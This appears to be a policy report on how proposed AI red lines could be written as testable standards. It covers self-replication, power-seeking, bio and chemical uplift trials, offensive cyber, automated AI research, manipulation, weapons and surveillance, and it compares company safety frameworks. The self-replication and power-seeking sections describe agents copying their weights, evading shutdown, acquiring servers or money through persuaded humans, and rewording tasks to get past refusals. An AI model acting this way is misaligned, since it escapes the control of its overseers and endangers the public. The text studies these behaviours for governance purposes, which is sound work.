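Drafters will find little national law to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that when these jurisdictions prohibit anything about general-purpose AI, they mostly prohibit uses of it. A clause about an agent's behaviour has to bind the developer, who can change the model, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy, which the developer no longer controls.

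The clause covers the whole agent because the surrounding software affects what a model can do. The Fudan team followed OpenAI's and Google's general method but changed that software, for example by making the agent plan three steps ahead. Benchmark scores are a better basis than training compute for deciding which agents to test, because a compute threshold aimed at the largest models would miss the small ones that replicated at Fudan. In the 2025 experiment, Pan and colleagues saw replication only in models that averaged more than 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability.

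The draft prohibits an agent from replicating, whereas the example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would ban the ability to replicate. Palisade's results make such a ban difficult to apply, because people can already download models that replicate in tests, and no developer can recall them. But a rule that applies only once an agent has escaped may come too late. A standard can therefore use the ability as a capability threshold and require tighter containment for any agent that can replicate in tests, even if it has never tried to do so outside them.

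The baseline for self-replication is the number of authorised copies, which an auditor can look up. A red line on weapons advice would need a more complicated baseline, such as what the same person could achieve without AI. Drafters must also decide how to treat failed attempts. If a firewall stops an agent from sending its weights abroad, no unauthorised copy exists, but the attempt is still serious evidence about the agent's behaviour. The standard could treat such an attempt as a warning level that obliges the developer to investigate.

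Counting refusals as failures can cut a measured success rate by more than half. One of Palisade's Qwen models refused to take part in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in nine, a success rate of 19% without the refusals and 7% with them. For GPT-5.4, the two figures are 33% and 15%. The higher figure is the better measure of ability, since Air and colleagues found that rewording the task could get past a refusal. The lower figure is closer to how the model responded across all the prompts. A standard should require testers to report both, and it should set the time allowed, because an agent that fails within the 40 minutes that the Fudan team gave its smaller models might succeed in a day.

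Whoever bears the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The commentary on the OECD's site would put that burden on developers once the red line is precise enough. It also acknowledges that developers of many current language models probably could not show that their systems will stay within such a line. A strict rule might therefore keep most frontier models off the market. Supporters accept this and say that developers should redesign their systems. Opponents can reply that this amounts to a moratorium, and they are right that a technical committee has no mandate to impose one. A government should decide openly whether doubt is enough to block a model, and leave the committee to specify what evidence is required.

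Testing before release is not enough for this red line. The duty has to cover internal use, because an agent working inside the company that built it may be closer to the weights than any customer's agent is. It also has to cover training runs in which the model can use tools. After release, a new tool or a software update can give an agent abilities it lacked during testing. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a closed-door session in London wanted compulsory monitoring and periodic outside checks for systems with many users.

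The deadline for responding to a breach has to match the speed of replication. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A duty to report within a day would therefore achieve little without automatic detection and shutdown. Fines and liability have to come from legislation, since a certification body can do little more than withdraw its certificate.

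Some exemption for research is unavoidable, because testers have to let agents replicate to measure whether they can. Isolation limits the danger. Hintze, for example, ran his replicators without network access and confined each to its own directory. An exemption for national security is more contentious. The London participants expected governments and companies to invoke the race with China and to argue that superficial human oversight satisfies the rule. Such an exemption would fail the universality criterion and might leave some of the most capable agents outside the prohibition. If governments insist on one, the clause can at least require a named official to approve each case, with an expiry date and a record that inspectors may read.

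### Why power-seeking resists the same treatment

The OECD site's commentary uses the Beijing statement's red line on power-seeking as an example of a bad fit, because it is unclear whether the line would cover a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power to finish a harmless task. The commentary suggests that power-seeking could be defined as an action that gives the system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future".

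That definition covers much ordinary work, because an agent becomes more capable whenever it saves notes, installs a software library or receives a password from its user. The word "substantially" is supposed to exclude such cases, but nobody has a way to add up money, passwords and influence over people. The grey-zone method works for self-replication because the cases differ in facts that an auditor can check, such as where a copy is and who approved it. Cases of power-seeking often differ only in the agent's purpose. For example, an agent may rent a server to finish a calculation or to make itself harder to switch off.

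The commentary also suggests listing special cases. Participants at the London session proposed some that an auditor could check, including a ban on advanced models' access to the hardware that hosts them and to large financial or cloud-computing services. They also recognized that a capable model could persuade a person to obtain the money or the server on its behalf. A list of forbidden permissions is worth having, but an agent could comply with all of it and still gain power. This is a severe form of the specification problem, and a standards committee would do better to call such a list a set of access controls than a red line on power-seeking.

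### A fixed prohibition with a technical annex

A clause that names benchmarks and tools will soon be out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem by separating the prohibition from the lists that inspectors use. Its definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical, including those not yet invented, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

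The lists, called schedules, are in an annex. The *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, explains that the schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A state that makes an unlisted poison for use in war still violates the treaty. The quantities in the next table determine only when a site must report its activity and when inspectors may visit. They come from the UK government's guide for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), and its counterpart for Schedule 3.

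| Chemicals | A site must declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other chemicals in Schedule 2, part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Making a chemical weapon from 900 grams of a listed chemical is prohibited even though the quantity is below the first threshold. An AI standard could work the same way. The ban on unauthorised replication would apply to every agent, and the benchmark score in Annex A would determine only which developers have to test and report. If that score were set too high, a dangerous agent might go untested but would still be subject to the ban.

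The convention also makes the annex easier to change than the main text. Under Article XV, a change to the schedules takes effect if the treaty's executive council recommends it and no member state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the full conference of members decides. An amendment to the main text fails if a single state votes against it. Member states have extended the lists, and the 2024 edition of the OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* includes 84 chemicals newly added to Schedule 1, the most strictly controlled list. When deciding whether to add a chemical, member states have to consider the criteria in the treaty's *Annex on Chemicals*, such as whether anyone has used the chemical as a weapon and how closely its structure resembles that of a listed one. An AI annex would need comparable criteria, so that a committee dominated by developers could not raise the score until no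 model required testing.

At least one proposed AI treaty takes this approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty whose technical details would probably be set out outside the treaty itself. It cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

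AI capabilities are harder to measure against a threshold than quantities of a chemical. Competent teams can disagree about what a model can do, as the Fudan experiments showed, while two competent laboratories will agree on whether a drum holds 10 kilograms. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once most of them score near the maximum, so an AI annex would need revision far more often than the schedules, which list chemicals whose toxicity doesn't change. Giving every state 90 days to object may be too slow when success at replication can rise from 6% to 81% in nine months, as it did between the two Claude models.

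## Which proposed red lines can be defined precisely enough to test

Few proposed red lines concern anything as easy to locate as a copy of a model. The Future Society reported on draft wordings from the London session of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law in December 2025. The 76 participants came from 16 countries and included people from AI safety institutes and frontier AI companies. Their drafts had notable support in the discussion groups but did not represent a consensus. They range from a ban on AI that can trigger a nuclear launch to a right to contest AI-driven decisions, and some are much easier to test than others.

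### Biological and chemical weapons

The Athens draft on weapons of mass destruction would forbid AI systems to give any information that can help malicious actors develop them. Read literally, it would cover much of a university chemistry course. A testable red line has to prohibit uplift instead, meaning the increase in what a person can do with AI's help compared with a stated baseline. A team at Amazon and its outside specialists have published an unusually complete definition. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set these conditions for "material uplift":

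- The user is a non-expert. For chemistry, this means somebody who has passed at least one college-level course but has not completed a degree in the subject.
- The baseline is what such a person can plan with public tools, such as a search engine.
- The planned attack aims at 100 or more casualties.
- On at least one measure of a plan's quality, the model makes a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level and equals at least 10% of the measure's range.
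- The difference appears both when people write a plan with the model from the start and when they use it to revise a plan they made without it.

Gupta and colleagues used this definition to test an unreleased model in a study with 527 participants, who planned attacks in the role of fictional characters. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. The model provided material uplift only in the radiological domain. Amazon then added training data and updated its filters, and the revised model no longer crossed the threshold.

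A different measure would have changed the verdict. The experts also judged whether the model's instructions matched those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The instructions did so in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the domain, which was above the team's 10% threshold for this measure. Under a standard that tested only the quality of instruction, the model would have failed in all four domains.

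The rule about 10% of the range would also pass a model that experts judged to raise a plan's chance of success from 1% to 5%, because the difference is only four percentage points, even though success would be five times as likely. Such a ratio can matter a great deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in laboratory work with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. For rare outcomes, a standard should limit the ratio as well as the difference.

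Nobody carried out the plans in Amazon's study, so the experts had to guess whether the plans would work. Other researchers have tested novices on harmless tasks in real laboratories. METR (2026), a research group whose staff helped run one such trial, reports that OpenAI's o3 model already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in early 2025, but that it was unclear whether a novice could put such help to practical use.

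Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results of that trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without their safety filters. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

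Whether those models would cross a red line depends on where the standard places the burden of proof. They pass if the standard fails a model only when a trial finds a significant difference, but a developer can then improve its chances of passing by recruiting fewer people. They fail if the standard requires the trial to rule out a doubling of success, because the range extends beyond 2. The second rule is safer but expensive. With a baseline of 6.6%, a trial needs about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

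The choice of task matters just as much. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology problems on a computer, with AI models from roughly the same period. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave beginners a simpler practical task, making bacteria produce a marker peptide. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, a novice's failure at an advanced procedure is only weak evidence of safety, and a standard should test basic tasks separately.

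Results also go out of date quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the trial's conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. A model from 2026 recommended the right ones. A trial that takes eight weeks in a laboratory and months to analyse is too slow to determine whether a company may release its next model. But it can show which scores on quicker tests correspond to real uplift, and a standard could then set its threshold on those tests.

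All this concerns novices, but in September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Uplift to an expert is harder to define because the baseline is the expert's own unaided work, which varies from person to person. Few experts are available to recruit for trials, and a vaccine researcher may ask the same question as a weapons maker. A standard could require trials with novices now, but for experts it would have to rely more on checks of who is asking and why.

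The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the obvious body to define misuse of AI in chemistry. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* credits it with having begun a list of misuse risks that could form the basis of red lines. However, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the OPCW's scientific advisers, only recommends that the organisation develop a list of signs that somebody is misusing AI. The report suggests a few, such as unusual queries on platforms that plan chemical syntheses and anonymous access for sensitive requests. These signs could help a national authority notice a suspicious user, but they do not measure the model itself, and the advisers set no level at which a model becomes unacceptable.

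The OPCW's advisers discuss "red-flag" tests, which a company would run before release to find dangerous abilities, and filters that block attempts to design prohibited chemicals. A filter based only on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules would have large gaps. The advisers point out that thousands of compounds related to known chemical weapons may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. A test would therefore have to cover any compound of comparable toxicity, and chemists would have to judge the answers that a list can't settle.

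### Offensive cyber and Claude Mythos Preview

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. At minimum, this covers:

- mass social engineering, in which novices use AI to trick large numbers of people into giving up their passwords;
- autonomous attacks on hardened critical infrastructure, carried through from the first step to the last;
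- finding and exploiting zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles".

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test case for this wording. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The programme is called Project Glasswing.

The published evidence on social engineering is thin. Epoch AI's 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, draws on about fifteen benchmarks, none of which focuses on tricking people. A test would not be hard to design. A company could send consenting employees simulated phishing messages that a novice had prepared, some with the model and others with an ordinary phishing kit, and compare how many employees gave up a password in each case.

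The best evidence about attacks on infrastructure comes from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over fully, about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It initially failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. Epoch AI reports that the version released to Glasswing partners later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed. The standard would therefore have to state which version of a model a result covers.

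Neither result shows that the model could attack a hardened target. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and plans tests with monitoring and live responses. What counts as "hardened" will remain a matter of opinion until evaluators agree on a reference network with a stated level of defence.

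Of the conditions, Mythos Preview came closest to meeting the one on zero-days. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, it found and exploited such flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI is more confident about the model's ability to exploit known flaws, which it estimates is about seven months ahead of the trend.

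The condition requires a comparison between the speed of attack and the speed of repair, which none of these figures provides. For a sample of newly discovered flaws, a tester could compare the time the model needs to produce a working attack with the time until most users have installed the fix. The result would depend on the defenders as well as the model. If software companies halved their repair times, a model that had crossed the line could fall back below it without being changed.

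Anthropic did not cross this red line as the Global Call words it, even if Mythos Preview met all three conditions, because Anthropic controlled the release. If it had offered the model to everyone in April, there would have been a strong case that it had crossed the line. Epoch AI expects that wide availability would have required much faster patching to prevent a big increase in successful attacks, which is close to what the zero-day condition describes.

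Focusing on release also allows defensive use. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. A ban on the ability itself would have denied them this help. But a standard that permits defensive use has to define a controlled release, including who may have access, how the developer checks their identity, what it logs and how well it protects the weights.

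IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as a differential access programme for a few major technology companies. A hospital that runs the same kind of software has to wait for those companies' repairs. If Epoch AI's trend holds, ordinary frontier models would reach the level of Mythos Preview by about November 2026, so controlling one company's release gives defenders only months of advantage.

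### Automated AI research

Participants at the Athens Roundtable discussed an outright ban on AI systems that update their own weights in real time. An auditor could test this fairly easily by taking a digital fingerprint of the weights and checking later that every change has a signed approval. But the ban would not cover a model that writes the code and plans the training runs for its successor while its own weights stay the same, which is much closer to what many researchers fear.

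For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them about red lines and related questions in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former staff of frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They disagreed about red lines, which leaves a standards committee without a clear mandate, but almost all favoured measures to increase transparency.

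A forecasting researcher raised the central objection, which also applies to self-replication, that a more concrete limit corresponds less closely to the danger. Here the danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors with less and less human involvement. A score on a coding benchmark is concrete, but a model could reach it and still have poor judgement about which experiments to run. Another model might score lower and be better at research. Other participants worried that a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would achieve nothing.

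The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many take each side, because the sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments. That definition is closer to a capability threshold than to a prohibition, so participants who supported red lines may not have wanted a ban.

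Supporters of a precise limit can reply that evaluators should measure the feared effect more directly. One of the interviewees proposed measuring how much AI speeds up research inside frontier companies. A company could randomly assign comparable research tasks to staff with and without AI, then compare the time they take and the quality of the results. A standard could combine this with the length of the tasks models complete alone, so that a developer could not stay under the limit by doing badly on a single benchmark.

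This brings the measure closer to the risk, but a gap remains. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast and coding takes up half of a researcher's time. The whole job then goes only 1.67 times as fast, because 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 5) = 1.67. The company's overall progress may rise by even less if it lacks the computing power to run more experiments, a constraint that came up in 11 of the interviews. A baseline is also becoming harder to establish, because researchers who have used AI every day for years make a poor control group when they work without it.

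Somebody would still have to choose the limit. One interviewee suggested a tenfold speed-up as a milestone, while several Athens participants thought any limit on a continuous process would be arbitrary. That alone is a weak objection, because a voting age of 18 is also arbitrary and officials apply it without difficulty. The lack of a reliable measure is a more serious problem. For now, it makes research speed a better basis for a warning level with compulsory reporting than for a red line. Many of the researchers who were sceptical of red lines still wanted such reporting.

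### Manipulation and children's safety

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would prohibit deploying systems whose powers of persuasion "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" and that are used to manipulate large populations. Testers can check the first condition. The Athens participants suggested comparing people working alone, people assisted by AI, and AI working alone. For example, volunteers could talk to either a professional campaigner or the model, and testers would record how much the volunteers' opinions changed.

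Proving that an influence is "material" is much harder. A trial needs about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in support for a candidate, if support starts at around 50%. It needs about 157,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a half-point change, which can decide a close election. Outside a trial, voters also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, and nobody can observe how the same person would have voted without the AI system. The Athens participants added that psychological effects differ between individuals and often appear late.

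Changing someone's opinion is not in itself harmful, either. A model that persuades smokers to quit would do well on the same test as one that spreads lies about an election. The Athens participants identified hidden loyalty, where a system secretly serves its provider instead of its user, as a key feature of unacceptable manipulation. Hidden loyalty is easier to test because an evaluator could ask for advice on two similar products, swap the labels so that each in turn appears to come from the provider, and see whether the recommendation follows the label. The test would show bias but would not measure how much harm it does.

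Several Athens participants feared that regulators may never act on some harms if they wait for the quantifiable evidence that companies demand. That concern is strongest for children, because an effect on their development could take years to show. Participants proposed rules for child-facing systems as strict as those for medicines, which would require developers to demonstrate safety before release. This would shift the burden of proof to developers but would not define what they should measure, whereas a medicine trial has a defined illness and outcome.

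Some proposed red lines on children's safety can be defined precisely because they prohibit an output, whatever its later effect. Under the clearest one, publicly deployed AI systems must not be able to generate child sexual abuse material. A single such image is a breach, so no baseline is needed. Testing is difficult because making these images is a crime in many countries, and testers would need legal permission or a safe substitute. A ban on encouraging children to hide conversations from their parents is also testable. An evaluator can pose as a child in thousands of simulated conversations and count the replies that encourage secrecy.

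### Autonomous weapons and surveillance

Limits on how a model is used need different evidence from limits on the model itself, because one organisation can follow the rule and another can break it with the same model. A police force could use a face-recognition system to find a missing child or to identify the people at a protest, and a laboratory test of the software cannot show which it is doing.

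The Athens draft on weapons contains both kinds of limit. It would require meaningful human control over the selection and attack of human targets, with explicit human confirmation before any lethal engagement. This requirement concerns the people around the machine. The draft would also prohibit any system that cannot tell combatants from civilians, which concerns the machine itself. A tester could measure the machine's error rate against that of trained soldiers shown the same scenes.

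A record that an officer pressed "confirm" is weak evidence of human control if the officer confirms every target. The Athens participants warned that inspectors would struggle to tell real control from such rubber-stamping. Inspectors could test for it by inserting deliberately wrong targets into exercises and counting how often officers reject them. They could also check how long officers had to decide and what information they saw. But officers may behave differently in an exercise than in combat, and few armed forces would let foreign inspectors watch either.

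Nuclear launch is simpler to define. The United States and China have agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. A breach would be an AI system with the authority or technical means to order a launch, and an inspector with full access could look for one by tracing the chain of command. No nuclear power is likely to grant that access. Some of the Athens discussion extended the rule to AI that only influences the decision, which is harder to define because almost any AI analysis of radar data could count.

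The Athens draft would prohibit AI systems from monitoring, profiling or targeting people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression. This is more precise than a ban on "mass surveillance", which doesn't specify how many people must be monitored for the ban to apply. An auditor could examine search logs, watch lists and the stated reason for each search. But an official can write "public order" as the reason for following an opposition politician, so the auditor also needs the power to interview staff and compare the searches with what happened to the people concerned.

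AI suppliers can write limits on use into contracts, but they may have little means of checking compliance. According to the Global Call's organisers, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the company refused to drop those limits in early 2026. Such a contract makes the customer's duties explicit, but to find a breach the supplier needs access to records that a military customer may classify.

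Other Athens drafts, which cover civilian uses, would be easier to audit. One would let advanced AI recommend actions in critical infrastructure but never execute them without human intervention, which an engineer can check by examining the system's permissions. Another would prohibit AI from deciding criminal sentences. A court's records show who signed a sentence, but if the judge adopts every recommendation, the auditor has the same rubber-stamping problem as with weapons.

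### How testable each domain is

This ranking is a judgement of how reliably a tester with the necessary access could recognise a breach. It does not reflect how dangerous each domain is.

| Rank | Domain | What a tester would examine | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Child sexual abuse material | Images the system produces | Testers need legal permission |
| 2 | Self-replication | Where copies are and who approved them | Results depend on the tools provided |
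| 3 | Offensive cyber | Attacks completed on a defended replica | No agreed level of defence |
| 4 | Biological and chemical weapons | Novices' success with AI and with only the internet | Trials are slow, and experts need another baseline |
| 5 | Surveillance | Search logs, watch lists and permissions | Officials can disguise their purpose |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch | Chain of command and rejected targets | Military secrecy and rubber-stamping |
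| 7 | Automated AI research | Speed of research with and without AI | Weak link to overall progress |
| 8 | Large-scale manipulation | Changes in belief against a control group | Small or delayed effects, and no agreed boundary with persuasion |

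## Thresholds already written by companies and legislators

AI developers had to decide what would count as dangerous help with a weapon before anyone had a reliable test for it. They recorded their decisions in safety frameworks, which are policies that tie capability thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had followed by mid-2025, after signing the Seoul commitments. If these frameworks share a limit, a standards committee could start from their wording.

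Most frameworks use the two-threshold sequence mentioned earlier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the first an "enabling capability threshold", which concerns the model's abilities. The second is an "acceptable training or deployment threshold", at which the developer judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough to continue. Companies describe the abilities in some detail but say much less about how they make that judgement. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon's is whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

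### Three developers on biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for models that could help less capable attackers make biological or chemical weapons. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

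| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Attackers with low to medium resources |
| Kind of help | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Meaningful help to create a known threat | Uplift that adds to the expected harm |
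| Baseline | None stated for this threshold | Tools available in 2021 | Reference scenarios that the company chooses |
| Severity | "Catastrophic damages" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Harm at "severe scale" |
| Response | Keep protections at least as strong as today's | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | Security controls, and a reviewed safety case before general release |

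A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing some step with the tools of 2021, a 4% chance with the best AI of 2023 and an 8% chance with a new model. The new model makes success four times as likely by OpenAI's 2021 baseline, but only twice as likely by a 2023 baseline, which Anthropic uses for its next threshold up. If a standard set the threshold at a threefold increase, the model would cross it only under the 2021 baseline.

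The frameworks differ more at that higher level, which concerns expert attackers and new weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it completes the whole production of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's threshold refers to a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. A model crosses it by letting this team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, if the resulting weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19. Because Anthropic's definition covers only novel weapons, a model that could make a known, regulated pathogen entirely by itself would meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

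The required responses differ even more. If OpenAI and Anthropic both judged a model extremely dangerous, only OpenAI would have promised to halt further development, until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Anthropic plans to extend its existing level of protection to a wider range of uses and to send governments advice on detecting such threats. It recommends much stronger security for the whole industry, roughly the fourth level on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, but says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

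### Yellow lines and red lines in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. They set a "red line" at a level of risk they consider intolerable and a lower "yellow line" as a warning. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone and needs only routine monitoring. If a model is between the two lines, its developer has to strengthen safeguards and control who may use it. If a model is above the red line, the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both.

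The laboratory's first technical report applied this scheme to the leading models of mid-2025 and found none above a red line. No model crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed it for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Models have become far more capable since then, so the results are a poor guide to current ones, but they show a problem with warning levels. A regulator cannot use the yellow zone to decide which model to examine first if nearly every model is in it.

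OpenAI's framework has a similar two-step structure. Its lower threshold, "High", requires safeguards before release, much as the yellow line does, and its upper threshold, "Critical", requires a halt. A common standard could therefore adopt the Chinese scheme without OpenAI having to reorganise its policy. Anthropic would have to change more, because it no longer promises to stop at a given level of ability regardless of what its competitors do.

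### A minimum that every developer already accepts

Some advocates of red lines propose merging the companies' thresholds into a single minimum, so that governments could say that every major developer already supports it. This makes good political sense because a law setting that minimum would only require these companies to do what they have already promised, and none could object that it favoured its rivals.

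The developers' own documents give the proposal some support. The Frontier Model Forum says the choice of baseline would benefit from a shared industry approach. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. It suggests that, in the shorter term, standards organisations and auditors could review the arguments under voluntary schemes.

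A clause that every developer already accepts can prohibit only what every framework prohibits. Wherever two frameworks differ, the drafters have to take the more permissive one. For biological and chemical weapons, the result might read:

*A developer shall not release a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical weapon capable of killing thousands, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2023, until it has safeguards against such use.*

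The figure of thousands is OpenAI's, because a lower figure would cover harms outside its definition of severe harm. The year 2023 is the later of the two fixed baselines, so a model reaches the threshold later. The clause restricts release but not development, because the frameworks mostly require safeguards against misuse only when outsiders gain access. In the terms used earlier, the clause is a capability threshold with a conditional prohibition, not a red line.

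Even this draft would require more than some large companies have promised. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, compare their models with those already available. For Meta, these include other companies' frontier models, and for Microsoft, they include models that anyone can download. The baseline therefore rises each time a rival releases a more capable model. A clause with a moving baseline would suit these companies, but it would permit the gradual build-up of danger that the forum calls "risk creep".

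When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can usually remove its refusals and run it without the company's filters. If the standard counted only safeguards that survive such changes, it would come close to banning the open release of any model above the threshold, but counting all safeguards would let a company comply with a filter that users removed the next day.

The same exercise produces even less for AI that automates AI research. OpenAI sets its Critical threshold at either a superhuman research agent or a speed-up that delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic sets its threshold at either a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly results from automation. The two companies do not measure quite the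 same kind of speed-up, but a company whose progress tripled for a year could well be over Anthropic's threshold and under OpenAI's.

OpenAI would halt until it had specified safeguards. Anthropic would complete ambitious security projects, monitor its own AI development closely and publish a risk report for outside review. A merged clause could require the report and the review but not a pause, because only OpenAI has accepted a pause regardless of what its competitors do.

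### Objections to the merged line

Critics of the merged line say that the companies' terms are too vague to enforce. The table supports this criticism, since "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe scale" would all fail the ISO rule that requirements must be verifiable. The drafters could replace these terms with numbers, as Amazon's researchers did for "material uplift", but at least one developer, Anthropic, has replaced numbers with general requirements. Until October 2024, its policy specified a share of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities and a sixfold safety buffer between tests. Anthropic removed these figures because new research could make specific methods outdated, and because the science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

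Anthropic (2026) also records where the company fell short in the first year of its policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, for example, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The company concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance. The three-day delay was trivial, but anyone could recognise it as a breach because the rule contained a number. An auditor could not be as certain about whether an argument for safety was "strong".

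Safeguards raise the same problem as abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, argues that OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The merged clause above does not specify a required level of confidence either.

A more serious objection is that companies revise thresholds as their models approach them. The table lists some of the main changes, with a judgement in the last column about how each one affected the company's obligations.

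| Date | Company | Revision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | The ability to replicate autonomously leads to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards | Looser |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | New threshold for AI that significantly advances AI development | Stricter |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Stricter |
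| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion is no longer a tracked risk | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards now depends on competitors | Looser |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrower definition of dramatic acceleration in AI research | Looser |

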